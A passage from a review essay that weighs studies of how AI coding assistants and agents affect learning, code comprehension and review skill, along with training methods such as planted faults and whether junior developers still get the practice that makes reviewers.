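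Lee also complains that nobody could repeat the trial exactly, because the researchers did not name the interview website or publish the full instructions they gave the assistant, and they published only examples of the quiz questions. They did register their plan and grading rules in advance and release their notes on the recordings, so others can at least check how they sorted people into patterns.

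Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, says it is obvious that people learn less when they hand a task to AI, but he disputes the finding that AI didn't make people faster. Many AI users retyped the assistant's code instead of pasting it, and he calculates that the rest were 25% faster than the unaided group. By the researchers' count, nine people retyped code, nine pasted it, four did some of both, and four mostly wrote their own. Retyping was slow and didn't noticeably improve quiz scores. But his calculation removes some of the slowest people from the AI group and none from the unaided group, so 25% probably overstates how much AI sped up these participants. It may be a better estimate for people using coding agents, which edit the files themselves.

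Goedecke also wonders why the researchers used GPT-4o when much better models were available, and whether a stronger model would have caused AI users fewer problems. It might have, but GPT-4o could already solve both tasks completely. If people learn by resolving errors, users of a model that caused fewer errors might also learn less.

He argues that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall if they complete more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much per task, as in his example, would need to complete a third more tasks in the same time to keep up. In the trial, the AI group's average score was also about 75% of the unaided group's, but its average time would have allowed only about 9% more tasks. People who delegated everything worked about 28% faster but would have needed to complete about 70% more tasks to keep up.

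These calculations are crude, because participants could answer some questions from what they already knew, and a second task often repeats the lessons of the first. The result could also change if an agent doubled or tripled the number of tasks a developer completed. Goedecke says he doesn't know whether completing more tasks makes up for the loss, and he suspects that nothing replaces working through a codebase by hand. He suggests that engineers may eventually have to spend perhaps a fifth of their time studying their own code, as doctors take courses to keep up their skills.

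## Tests with coding agents, students and delayed quizzes

Shen and Tamkin gave a chat assistant to developers who mostly had years of experience, and quizzed them right afterwards. Other researchers have run trials with a coding agent, with first-year students, and with tests two days or a week later. In several of these trials, people again knew less about code that AI had helped them write. But some trials with programmers showed no clear loss, and one trial outside programming showed a gain.

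### Building a game with an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, half of them with a coding agent. The students came from two US colleges and had been coding for 5.4 years on average. Most were working towards a master's degree or doctorate. Before starting, they took a 12-question quiz on HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the languages that control a web page's structure, appearance and behavior.

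The game was a variation on tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column. The page also had to show whose turn it was and the result. Students had 50 minutes, and nobody told them they would later have to answer questions about their code or extend it.

One group used Aider, an open-source agent running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It edited the files directly, displayed each edit for the student to accept or reject, and summarized what it had done. The other group used a chatbot running the same model, but it had no access to their code, supplied at most five lines of generic code at a time, and helped only with syntax. The trial therefore compares having an agent write the code with writing it yourself with a little help. An ordinary chat assistant would have written the whole game on request, so the trial doesn't show how an agent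 compares with one.

The agent users finished sooner and met more of the game's requirements. All students then answered 12 questions that a language model had tailored to their own program. They saw only the snippets of code in the questions. Averaged over the four types of question, agent users scored about 67% and chatbot users about 84%.

| What the question asked | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
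| Which named elements and functions the code contains | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is from their own code | 59% | 96% |
| What a piece of code is for | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if the code changed in a given way | 74% | 75% |

The overall gap is large, at more than 0.8 standard deviations, but not all of it matters for review. It was widest when students had to recognize their own code, which a reviewer with the code on screen doesn't need to do. The gap on questions about what code is for is more worrying, because someone who doesn't know a function's purpose can't tell whether it does what it should.

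The groups scored almost the same on questions that asked them to predict the effect of a change. These questions are the closest to what a reviewer does when working out that the paging function returns 10 for 105 records. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not its code. Both groups got about a quarter of the questions wrong, so they weren't trivial. But each student answered only three of them, so the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 17 percentage points either way.

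The agent also made differences in skill hard to see in the finished games. Among chatbot users, students who did better on the background quiz built more accurate games. Among agent users, nearly everyone's game scored highly, so the quiz didn't predict accuracy, but it still predicted how well students understood their code. In one analysis of the agent users that adjusted for how they prompted the agent, students who scored 10 points higher on the background quiz scored about 6 points higher on comprehension. Balepur and colleagues conclude that novices with agents submit code as accurate as experts' but understand it less. By "novice" they mean a student with a low background score, who may have been programming for years.

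Reviewing the agent's edits carefully may have helped. The seven students who sometimes accepted edits file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while the six who sometimes accepted edits just by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. The careful reviewers had also done better on the background quiz, so the difference may not come from reviewing. They still scored below the chatbot group's average, which is some evidence against the teaching view if reading an agent's work is supposed to replace writing code.

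Asking for explanations was associated with high scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial, but not here. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%. But such requests made up less than 5% of all prompts, so the study barely tested whether students learn from explanations. Most prompts just repeated the game's requirements.

### Extending the game without the agent

Students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, color the symbols and create a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Students who had used the agent earlier met about 4 percentage points more of the new requirements, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points fewer to 24 points more. The trial doesn't establish whether using the agent made students better or worse at extending their own program.

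When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of each student's original game, the agent users' small advantage reversed. They attribute this to two opposing effects. In a simplified model, starting with better code raised the agent users' extension scores by about 18 points, while weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20. Neither effect explains a further difference of about 6 points in their favor, which could easily be chance.

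The adjustment is meant to compare students who started the extension with equally good games. But the comparison is misleading because the agent itself had made the games better. Suppose almost every agent user completes 90% of the original game, while only the strongest chatbot users do. Comparing students with 90%-complete games then compares average programmers who had the agent with strong programmers who didn't. The strong programmers would probably extend their games better even if the agent hadn't harmed anyone's understanding. Balepur and colleagues also controlled for background quiz scores, which reduces this problem, but the quiz's 12 multiple-choice questions measure ability only roughly.

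The adjusted result fits the idea that better starting code helped agent users make up for weaker understanding, but it can't establish whether weaker understanding hurt their performance, or by how much. The study also didn't randomly assign how well students understood their code. A stronger test would be to repair every student's game to the same standard before the extension task. For an employer, the unadjusted result may be more useful, since people who work with an agent normally keep the code it wrote.

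### First-year students, two days later

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested people much closer to beginners. Their participants were 55 computer science students at the University of New South Wales in Sydney who were taking their first programming course or had recently finished it. All but two had at most a year's experience with C, the language of the tasks, though 16 had programmed in some language for three years or more.

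Students had 30 minutes to complete three short C functions of increasing difficulty. Twenty-nine could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4.5, and 26 could use Google with its AI features turned off. Afterwards, without seeing their code, they answered ten open questions, some about general programming concepts and others about details of their own solutions. They answered the same questions again 48 hours later. Three markers, who didn't know which students had used ChatGPT, scored the answers.

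| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the coding tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall quiz, immediately | 41% | 53% |
| Recall quiz, 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The recall gap was still there two days later, which partly answers Lee's complaint that Shen and Tamkin tested people only immediately afterwards. Neither group forgot much, and the groups did not clearly differ in how fast they forgot. However, answering a question once helps people remember the answer, and the students knew that a follow-up was coming. Scores might have fallen further, and perhaps by different amounts in the two groups, if the only quiz had come two days later without warning.

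It's unclear whether the ChatGPT users had a weaker grasp of C or just remembered less of their own code, because Bergh and Vassar combine both kinds of question in one score. One question asked students to recall a line of their own code. Immediately after the tasks, 22 of the 26 web-search students could do so accurately, compared with 14 of the 29 ChatGPT users. That is unsurprising if ChatGPT wrote the line, and it matters little for reviewing other code later, unlike a weaker grasp of C.

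The ChatGPT users also spent less time on the tasks, about 16 minutes compared with 24. Some of the gap may come from those eight minutes, which a conscientious student could spend studying the solution. Bergh and Vassar did not adjust for time because the tool itself affected how long students took, so adjusting would have removed part of the effect they wanted to measure. The same reasoning counts against adjusting for initial accuracy in the game experiment.

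### Looking for faults in one's own code

Most of these tests measure what people know about code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had people search for faults instead, which is closer to review. Their 35 participants ranged from undergraduates to professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method alone, wrote another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third.

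The researchers then planted four faults in each method the participant had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. A fault might be a plus changed to a minus or a number shifted by one. Participants could see the task description and knew the code contained faults.

| Code | Planted faults found | Wrong marks | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 3 of 127 | 2 min 3 s |
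| Written with the assistant | 80% | 4 of 116 | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 17 of 134 | 4 min 8 s |

People were therefore somewhat worse at checking code they had produced with AI than at checking their own, and much worse at checking code they had no part in producing. The first difference is less certain. In the researchers' model, people took about 22% less time per fault in their own code than in AI-assisted code, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

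A reviewer who receives a colleague's agent-written change is most like someone in the bottom row. A language model had written the ready-made solution for two of the three tasks. The person who directed the agent probably falls between the lower two rows, but this is a guess because nobody in this experiment used an agent.

The experiment may exaggerate how much writing code helps people check it. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Memory helps someone notice that a line has changed, but in a real review the mistake is usually there from the start. A programmer who wrote `count // page_size` by mistake would remember that line and see nothing wrong.

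As in the reviews of human-written code, professional experience didn't predict better performance. Each extra year of experience was associated with about 5% more time per fault found, while people who rated their general programming skill higher were faster. The 5% estimate compares people with the same self-rated skill, so it doesn't mean that more experienced people were slower overall.

### Giving up sooner on fractions and reading

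*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three much larger trials, with 1,222 people in total, but none involved programming. Two used fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test. During the practice problems, people in the AI group could ask GPT-5 for help, and it already had the solutions. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

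In the first fraction trial, people who had used AI solved 57% of these last problems, while people who had worked alone solved 74%. The figures were 71% and 77% in the second trial, and 76% and 89% in the reading trial. People who had used AI also skipped more problems in all three trials, although in the second trial this difference could be due to chance.

The second fraction trial gives the better estimate of the loss. In the first, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but anyone with AI could pass by asking it for the answers. This left more weak performers in the AI group. In the second, they used a pretest without AI instead, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

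In that second trial, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and the group without AI solved 77%. All three groups had done about equally well on the pretest, so prior ability is a less likely explanation for these differences than for the patterns in Shen and Tamkin's trial. However, the pretest had only three easy problems.

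These tasks resemble programming in that solving a fraction problem in several steps requires keeping track of intermediate values, as tracing a calculation through code does, and debugging also often takes persistence. But a programmer can run the program, read error messages and return to the problem later. Liu and colleagues' participants also earned the same fee whether they solved a problem or skipped it, and they practiced for only a few minutes. The trials make it plausible that programmers give up sooner after relying on AI, but researchers still need to test this with code.

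### Trials that found no loss, or a gain

A 2023 study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues of novices learning introductory Python on a website is more reassuring. According to Bergh and Vassar, access to AI improved the learners' coding but made no significant difference to their test scores, either immediately or a week later. This conflicts with the Sydney result, and the learners were tested after a longer delay.

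*AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) reports two lab experiments, with 107 and 69 students learning to code. A student's score was the percentage of the problems they had covered that they could solve. Students with access to a language model scored 3 to 4 percentage points lower in both experiments, but the margins of error were plus or minus 11 and 13 points, so access could have lowered scores moderately or raised them slightly. Among students with access, those who asked for more explanations scored higher, and those who asked for more solutions scored lower.

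Two small studies tested how well people understood code. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar codebase, with and without GitHub Copilot. They performed better with Copilot and understood the code about equally well either way. Students with higher comprehension were much more likely to inspect code right after writing it. Oertel and colleagues also mention an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension among 21 people. Samples this small could easily miss a moderate loss of comprehension. Still, adding features to a large existing program is closer to most professional work than writing one method from scratch.

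*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of programming education with 1,069 learners. Overall, learners with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on exams, a difference that could be chance. The result depended heavily on whether the exam allowed AI. Students who could use AI during the exam scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than students without AI. When the exam didn't allow AI, the difference was −0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.24. Exams that allow AI mostly measure what students can do with help, so the second figure is the relevant one for skill formation.

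The average effect was close to zero, but results varied widely between studies, so AI may have set students back considerably on some courses and helped them on others. Only four of the ten studies were experiments. Maier and colleagues also warn that researchers often didn't control whether students actually used AI, which tends to hide any effect, good or bad. These studies do have an advantage over an hour in a lab, because students on a course also have lectures, feedback and other exercises, which could make up for what they miss by using AI on one assignment.

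The clearest gain comes from a trial outside programming. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool, and about 70% of those did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students without access scored 56.3%, and those with access scored 7.2 points higher. A week later, the students who had been given access were still 3.9 points ahead, and their new essays, written without AI, got higher ratings from graders.

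Both groups spent the same amount of time on the task, so the result can't be due to AI users finishing early, as the Sydney result may be. Students with AI spent a little less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. They used AI mostly to explain concepts. The 9% of AI users who mainly had it do the work wrote better essays at first, but that advantage was gone a week later. This group was small and chose to work that way, so its results support the teaching view only weakly.

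The gain may not carry over to programming. The test covered facts from the reading, so an assistant that drafted sentences freed students to study those facts. In programming, writing and debugging are a large part of the skill, and a coding agent does both. Experience may matter as well. Contractor and Reyes cite research by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If programmers are similar, experienced ones would learn more from AI than junior ones. Assistants designed to teach, such as *AI Cosmos* (2026), which withholds complete solutions, may also work differently from the general tools in these trials.

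### The results side by side

The table compares people who had AI with people who didn't, except in the study by Balepur and colleagues, where the comparison group had a restricted chatbot. "SD" means standard deviations.

| Study | Participants | AI tool | Time of test | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | Chat assistant | Immediate | Quiz on a new library | Lower by 0.74 SD |
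| Balepur and colleagues | 54 computer science students | Coding agent | Immediate | Questions about own code | Lower by more than 0.8 SD |
| Bergh and Vassar | 55 early programming students | ChatGPT | Immediate; 48 hours | Recall quiz | Lower by 0.71 SD; 0.77 SD |
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, academics and developers | Chat assistant | Same session | Planted faults found | 80%, compared with 88.5% |
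| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 adults | Chat assistant | Immediate | Fraction and reading problems | Lower by 0.20 to 0.45 SD |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Novices learning Python | AI code generator | Immediate; one week | Tests | No significant difference |
| *AI Meets the Classroom* | 107 and 69 students | Language model | Not compared here | Share of covered problems solved | Lower by 3 to 4 points, not significant |
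| *Faster but Not Wiser* | 15 graduate students | GitHub Copilot | After each task | Code comprehension | No significant difference |
| Maier and colleagues | 1,069 learners in ten studies | Mostly OpenAI models | End of instruction | Exams, where AI was barred | Lower by 0.06 SD, not significant |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Any AI tool | Immediate; one week | Tests on a technical topic | Higher by 0.28 SD; 0.21 SD |

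The effect sizes aren't directly comparable, because forgetting the names in a program differs from failing an exam. But the large losses all come from short sessions in which AI could do most of the work and the test covered that same work. The studies of whole courses found little difference on average. Either students make up the loss through other practice, or the studies failed to detect it because of their exams and loose control over AI use.

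Only Oertel and colleagues asked participants to look for faults, and they told the participants that the faults were there. No participant in any of these studies had to decide whether to approve an agent's change without knowing whether it was sound.

None of the studies follows people for years, either. A student who relies on an agent throughout a degree will avoid far more errors than a participant in a one-hour trial, but will also have years to run into others. Researchers would have to follow such students into their first jobs to find out whether the small losses add up.

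## Whether checking code can be taught directly

Novices can get better at locating faults after only a few hours of training, and beginners can repair small ones once a test has failed. This is not enough to show that checking code can be taught directly, because a reviewer has to notice faults that nobody has pointed out. In the two studies that come closest to testing whether training improves this skill, students were told that the code was wrong.

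Teachers also have to give students a reason to check code. AI models now solve most introductory exercises correctly, so students who read the AI's code carefully rarely find a mistake. One solution is to add bugs to the code on purpose.

### Planting faults in correct code

Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, tried teaching students to check code in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. For a take-home lab, students described a small function in plain English, and an assistant running GPT-4o mini wrote it. The platform then ran the code against hidden tests. If the code failed, students saw it unchanged, along with the failed tests. If it passed, the platform had the same model write up to five versions, each with a realistic bug, and showed students the first one that ran but failed the tests.

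Students could then edit the code or send the assistant another prompt. But the platform also put a fault into the next correct answer, so they could rarely finish a task by prompting alone.

One task was to find the position of the last zero in a list of numbers. A correct solution searches backwards from the end and returns the position of the first zero it meets. The platform changed one line:

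```
return i;        (correct)
return i + 1;    (shown to the student)
```

For the list 4, 0, 7, 0, 5, the code should return 3, because C numbers positions from zero, but the altered version returns 4. Other injected faults made the code count every negative number twice or sort a list in the wrong direction.

The data cover 917 students and 2,636 sessions, where a session is one student's work on one task. Students completed the task in about 90% of sessions. The table shows how they responded when the assistant's first answer in a session was faulty. "Natural" faults are the ones the platform didn't plant, and they often came from prompts that described the task badly.

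| First response | Injected fault | Natural fault |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code | 67.57% | 45.42% |
| Sent another prompt | 31.46% | 51.71% |
| Succeeded at once, all responses | 89.92% | 51.16% |
| Succeeded at once, among those who edited | 92.22% | 63.33% |
| Succeeded at once, among those who prompted | 87.74% | 43.30% |

The overall success rate of 89.92% is less impressive than it looks, because a new prompt counted as a success if the assistant's next answer, before the platform put any fault in it, would have passed the tests. When the platform injected a fault, the assistant had just solved the task, so almost any sensible follow-up would produce another correct solution. A student could therefore be counted as successful without finding the fault.

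The results for edits are more informative about the students. Students repaired the injected fault by hand, before sending another prompt, in about 62% of these sessions, compared with about 29% for natural faults. Both figures are the share who edited multiplied by their success rate. The platform injected a fault only when the rest of the code was right, so students had less to fix. The median edit changed 4 characters after an injected fault and 24 after a natural one. The higher repair rate therefore doesn't mean that injected faults taught students to repair code better.

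These results measure how well students could fix faulty code, not whether they would have noticed the fault on their own. The course had warned them that the assistant was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully. The failed tests then confirmed that this particular code was wrong, and could also hint at the cause. A student who sees that the answer is 4 when it should be 3 already has a good idea of what to look for. Students could also run the code as often as they liked, so some may have found the fix by trial and error.

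We also can't tell from the lab whether anyone learned from it, because Pădurean and colleagues had no comparison group and did not test the students later. About half of the students agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix, and one compared the exercise to training for chess with puzzles. The study does show that people in their first programming course can repair small faults in an AI's code when they know the code is wrong, so doing that doesn't take years of experience.

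### Learning where to look

In *Context-Specific Instruction*, 44 computer science undergraduates had to locate a fault without failing tests to guide them. The researchers assigned 11 students to each of four groups. The study describes them as novices, although they had an average of four years' programming experience, including only about five months in C#, the language of the tasks.

The participants attended four weekly sessions and a fifth after a three-week gap. In each session, they looked for the bug in a practice program before the researchers revealed where it was. They then took a test on a different program, without instructions. Most of the programs were 300 to 500 lines long. An answer counted as correct only if it named the exact faulty statement and described the fault consistently.

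The groups differed in the instructions they got during practice:

- **No instructions.** Students used their own methods.
- **General guidelines.** These had three steps: get an overview of the code, examine sections that may contain the bug, and check the resulting hypothesis.
- **Detailed steps.** These explained how to trace the program from its starting point, follow the data and compare each result with what it should be, but didn't mention any particular code.
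- **Detailed steps for the program at hand.** These named the files, functions and approximate lines to examine.

Before training, 30% to 40% of each group found the bug, usually after more than half an hour. After one practice task, 80% of the group with program-specific steps found the next bug, in about 13 minutes on average. In the other groups, 20% to 44% found it, and they took 27 to 31 minutes. The table shows accuracy in the last two sessions.

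| Instructions during practice | Fourth session | Fifth session, after the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 38% |
| General guidelines | 56% | 44% |
| Detailed steps | 44% | 44% |
| Detailed steps for the program at hand | 90% | 80% |

The gap between the last group and the others is large, but the groups are so small that one person changes a group's score by about ten points. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, the differences in the fifth session were not statistically significant, although the abstract presents them as significant.

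The fifth session is also a weak test of memory. It began with another practice task, for which three of the groups again had their instructions, so students had a refresher shortly before the test. The best group still did well after a three-week break, but how well it would have done without the refresher is unknown.

It's also unclear what this group learned. In one practice program, which finds the best route between two points, the instructions directed students to the search function and the lines that update its scores, one of which contained the planted bug. The tests had no such directions, so the students must have learned something they could use on a new program. But every planted bug was a logical error in the middle of a calculation, and the practice tasks made this pattern easy to notice. One student said they had learned to skim the overall structure and "go to the logical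 parts similar to what I practiced last time".

That is a reasonable way to start a search, but it may work less well when faults are elsewhere. The researchers had also told everyone that the program contained exactly one bug, in one statement, and that its output was wrong, but a reviewer doesn't know any of this.

The study is still useful to teachers because it shows how little general advice helped. Students given the three-step guidelines struggled to turn them into actions, and their accuracy fell at first. The group without instructions worked through the same number of programs and saw the answer after each practice task, but its accuracy rose only from 36% to 38%. Practice alone didn't seem to help much, although a few hours of it can't show what people learn from years of writing code.

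### Assistants that withhold the solution

Teachers can also let students use an AI assistant that doesn't give complete solutions. Assigning students to it at random avoids a weakness of Shen and Tamkin's trial, in which people chose how to use the AI.

*AI Cosmos* reports such a trial, run by the Tsinghua University team that built the system of the same name. The students, mostly first-year undergraduates, were learning algorithms for programming contests. One group had an unrestricted assistant. A second had the same model, instructed to act as a tutor and not to give complete solutions. A third used AI Cosmos, which had the same restriction but also gave students a workspace to write, run and debug their code.

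In each of two training sessions, students solved one problem with their assistant, a second with help only if they needed it, and a third alone. A week later, they took a contest-style test with two new problems. Two experts graded the programs without knowing which group had written them. They counted a problem as mastered if the program implemented the intended algorithm almost completely and correctly.

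| | AI Cosmos | Unrestricted assistant | Tutor without complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 19 | 17 | 18 |
| Average test score (out of 100) | 68.0 | 61.5 | 49.8 |
| Mastered both problems | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The differences in average score could be due to chance (p = 0.20). The clearest difference is that AI Cosmos users mastered more problems than students with the tutor (p = 0.024). But the researchers compared several outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one would look significant by luck.

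The results don't support the idea that withholding solutions is enough. Students with the tutor had the lowest average, below those who could ask for the answer. If AI Cosmos did help, it may be because the workspace let students run their programs and fix what went wrong. That would fit Shen and Tamkin's explanation that people learn by resolving errors.

Another reason for caution is that the team was evaluating its own product, although it registered its plan in advance and the graders didn't know who was in which group. It also analyzed only 54 of the 140 students it recruited. Some left because they already knew the material, but others may have dropped out because they were struggling, since students had to solve every training problem completely before moving on. If more struggling students left one group than another, the comparison would be unfair.

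The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether any of the three assistants was better than none. In the test, students wrote programs. Debugging your own attempt is good preparation for review, but these students never had to judge a finished program written by someone else.

### Agents that teach while they work

Developers at work are unlikely to accept an agent that refuses to finish the job. In *Agents That Teach*, Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026) at the consulting company Accenture propose that the agent write the code and a second system teach the developer about it afterwards. They want to restore what they call incidental learning, the knowledge people pick up while solving a problem for some other purpose.

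Their prototype, SHIELD, is an extension for a popular code editor. It works in five steps:

1. The coding agent records each change it makes, its reasons, the alternatives it considered and how confident it is.
2. SHIELD picks out the concepts involved and compares them with a map of what the developer already knows. It can start this map from code the developer wrote without AI.
3. If a concept seems new and worth learning, SHIELD adds a question about it to a list, which the developer can open at any time.
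4. If the answer reveals a gap, SHIELD writes a short lesson about that change.
5. After the lesson, it asks another question and updates the map.

In Mehra and colleagues' example, a developer asks an agent to fix the way a payment system resends failed messages. The old code retried at fixed intervals. The agent's version waits longer after each failure and adds a random delay so that many retries don't arrive at once. SHIELD then prompts the developer to explain the main idea behind the change, rates the answer as showing partial understanding, and provides a lesson.

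Nobody has yet tested whether developers learn from SHIELD. Mehra and colleagues report only "promising feedback" from demonstrations inside their company and list user studies as future work.

The design matches the one clear lesson of the bug-location study, because it ties its teaching to the code in front of the developer. But it is better suited to teaching developers why an agent made a change than to teaching them to doubt it, because SHIELD bases its lessons on the agent's own account of the change. Suppose an agent writes the paging function that rounds down and describes it as correct. SHIELD might usefully teach the developer how the `//` operator works, but it might also repeat the agent's explanation that dividing the number of records by the page size gives the number of pages. The developer could then answer the final question correctly and still approve the faulty code.

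Developers can also ignore the questions, since SHIELD never interrupts their work. This makes the system easier to tolerate, but developers on tight deadlines may be the least likely to open the list, and they are probably also the most likely to delegate without reading the code.

### From exercises to real reviews

The value of this training depends on transfer, meaning whether people can use what they learned in a different situation. A student who can repair `return i + 1` in a lab needs to be able to catch a similar bug later in a large change that appears to work.

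The size of agents' changes is probably the smaller obstacle. The Auckland tasks were single functions, whereas an agent may change dozens of files at once. But the programs in the bug-location study were longer than many pull requests, and students with good guidance learned to navigate them. The kind of fault may matter more. In both studies, most faults were in a statement the student could see. The vacation code that Braz and colleagues tested lacked a check for negative numbers, so there was no wrong line to find. Teachers could include such faults by deleting a check instead of altering one. One of the Auckland faults was similar, because the platform removed the starting value of a counter.

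Going from known faults to silent ones is harder. In the Auckland lab, about 93% of the first answers that contained code were faulty, and in the bug-location study every program was. Assuming that all code was wrong would almost always have been correct in these studies, but it would usually be a mistake at work, where most changes may be sound.

This kind of training could therefore make people quicker to suspect a fault (the criterion c) without making them better at telling faulty code from sound code (d′). The extra suspicion might still help reviewers who trust agents too much, but it could fade after a few weeks in which every change turns out to be fine.

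People seem to miss flaws partly because they don't suspect them, since reviewers in the password experiment found far more once someone told them to look. The closest thing to successful training on silent faults is the feedback that Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants halfway through their tasks, after which they fixed more of these faults. But this took place in one sitting, with no comparison group, and the researchers didn't check whether participants were still as careful later.

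People who learn to check code in a class also have to keep doing it at work when nobody requires it. A master's course at the University of Melbourne, in which teams of five build software for outside clients, gives some idea of what students do with review help in a realistic project. Oliveira, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning*, added an AI reviewer that used a checklist to comment on the students' pull requests but didn't supply corrected code.

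In 2023, 27 of 29 teams used the AI reviewer, but in 2024 only 17 of 34 did, even though the tool had become more reliable and the quality of code reviews counted towards the grade. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the novelty had worn off and that students were saving the tool for important changes. In both years, students made further changes to about a third of the pull requests that the AI had reviewed (24 of 75 in 2023 and 33 of 100 in 2024).

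These figures show little about whether students learned to review, because neither the number of later changes nor the number of teams using the tool measures how well students could find faults themselves. The researchers also counted any later change to the pull request, whether or not it dealt with the AI's comments. In their detailed example, the quoted comments are mostly about missing documentation, but the changes that followed included fixes to the login system. Students may also have been right to ignore some comments.

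A better test could build on the Auckland platform. Pădurean and colleagues suggest comparing students who work with injected faults to students who work without them, then testing both groups on new tasks. To measure detection, the later test would have to mix sound code with faulty code, hide the failing tests and ask students whether they would approve each change. Researchers could then count the faults students missed and the sound changes they rejected.

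Even a good result would not show whether training can replace years of writing code. To find that out, the test would also need to include experienced developers who had never had the training, and beginners who had spent the same number of hours writing programs by hand.

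## Whether junior developers still get the practice that makes reviewers

Developers get years of practice at checking code in a first programming job, compared with the few hours a course can give them. Agents can now do many of the small tasks that juniors used to learn from, and some senior engineers say they no longer give those tasks to juniors. Nobody has yet measured whether juniors become worse reviewers as a result.

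### How small tasks teach people to review

Suppose a junior developer's first task is to calculate the number of pages in the customer list, and they write `count // page_size`. A senior colleague reviewing the change asks what happens with 105 records. The junior tries it, sees that five customers are missing and fixes the line. On the next task, the junior tests an awkward number before anyone asks, and a year later they ask a newer developer the same question. If the senior gives the task to an agent instead, the senior still gets practice at reviewing, but the junior loses the chance to make the mistake and be corrected.

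Corrections also teach juniors how a particular team works. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) draws on interviews with 15 developers, most of whom had more than six years' experience and had supervised or mentored juniors several times. They expected juniors to pick up both documented and unwritten standards over time or by talking to senior colleagues, but thought an agent would improve only if the user gave it better instructions and context. A senior who corrects an agent instead of a junior may therefore end up with better instructions but not a second person who can catch the mistake.

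Even junior developers who are still given a task may get less practice from it if they use an agent. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) gave 24 developers the kind of task that introduces people to an existing codebase, and compared GitHub Copilot's agent with its chat assistant. The agent cut the average time by 61.7%, but the code was not significantly more correct. Developers also shifted from actively collaborating with the tool to passively supervising it, which Appelt and Glauben fear could erode skills.

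However, agents also do some work that juniors would not otherwise have done. In Anthropic's survey of its own staff, respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. Some of it was small repairs that teams usually put off, which is the sort of task people imagine juniors doing.

### What seniors and students in South Korea said

For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea. The seniors had at least six years in the industry. The paper calls the students and graduates "juniors", although none had yet started a career. Yu and Moon chose South Korea because they expected AI's effects to appear early there. Its workers have adopted AI unusually fast, and its large technology companies have mostly stopped recruiting juniors in yearly groups.

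The seniors generally said that AI had taken over routine coding, first attempts at debugging, and documentation. A startup founder had let many junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and noticed "no impact whatsoever". He couldn't think of anything a junior did better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won (roughly $70). Yet he had started his own career doing the work he now gives to AI. As a part-time developer, he wrote code as told, debugged every day and retested whatever came back. He also called it a serious problem that nobody knows who will become the next senior.

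His report of no impact covers nine months at most, because the interviews took place in March 2026. A company that stops training juniors wouldn't run short of seniors for several years, so the cut would look harmless at first even if the practice view is right. It is also unclear how experienced he is, because Yu and Moon give him more than twelve years in their text and six to seven in their table of participants.

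One senior disagreed with the others. He said juniors at his large electronics company do much the same work and learn much the same things from it as before, except that they now have AI. Yu and Moon suggest that large companies with formal training programs may protect junior work that a startup would hand to AI to save money. They present this as a hypothesis because it rests on comparing one company with another.

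All eight students said they could now get good results at university without the struggle they remembered from before AI. One said, "I don't know what not to do," explaining that they had seen only good examples. A senior developer said that people earn that title by knowing how work should not be done. Another student had tried to do assignments without AI, but gave up because classmates using ChatGPT were getting nearly perfect scores and courses graded students against each other.

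That student also compared two related courses in which he got the same grade. He felt he had learned much more in the machine learning course, whereas the deep learning course mostly made him better at using ChatGPT. Yu and Moon say this happened under "nearly controlled conditions", which is too strong for one student's memory of two different courses. The deep learning course may have taught him less because he already knew some of the material.

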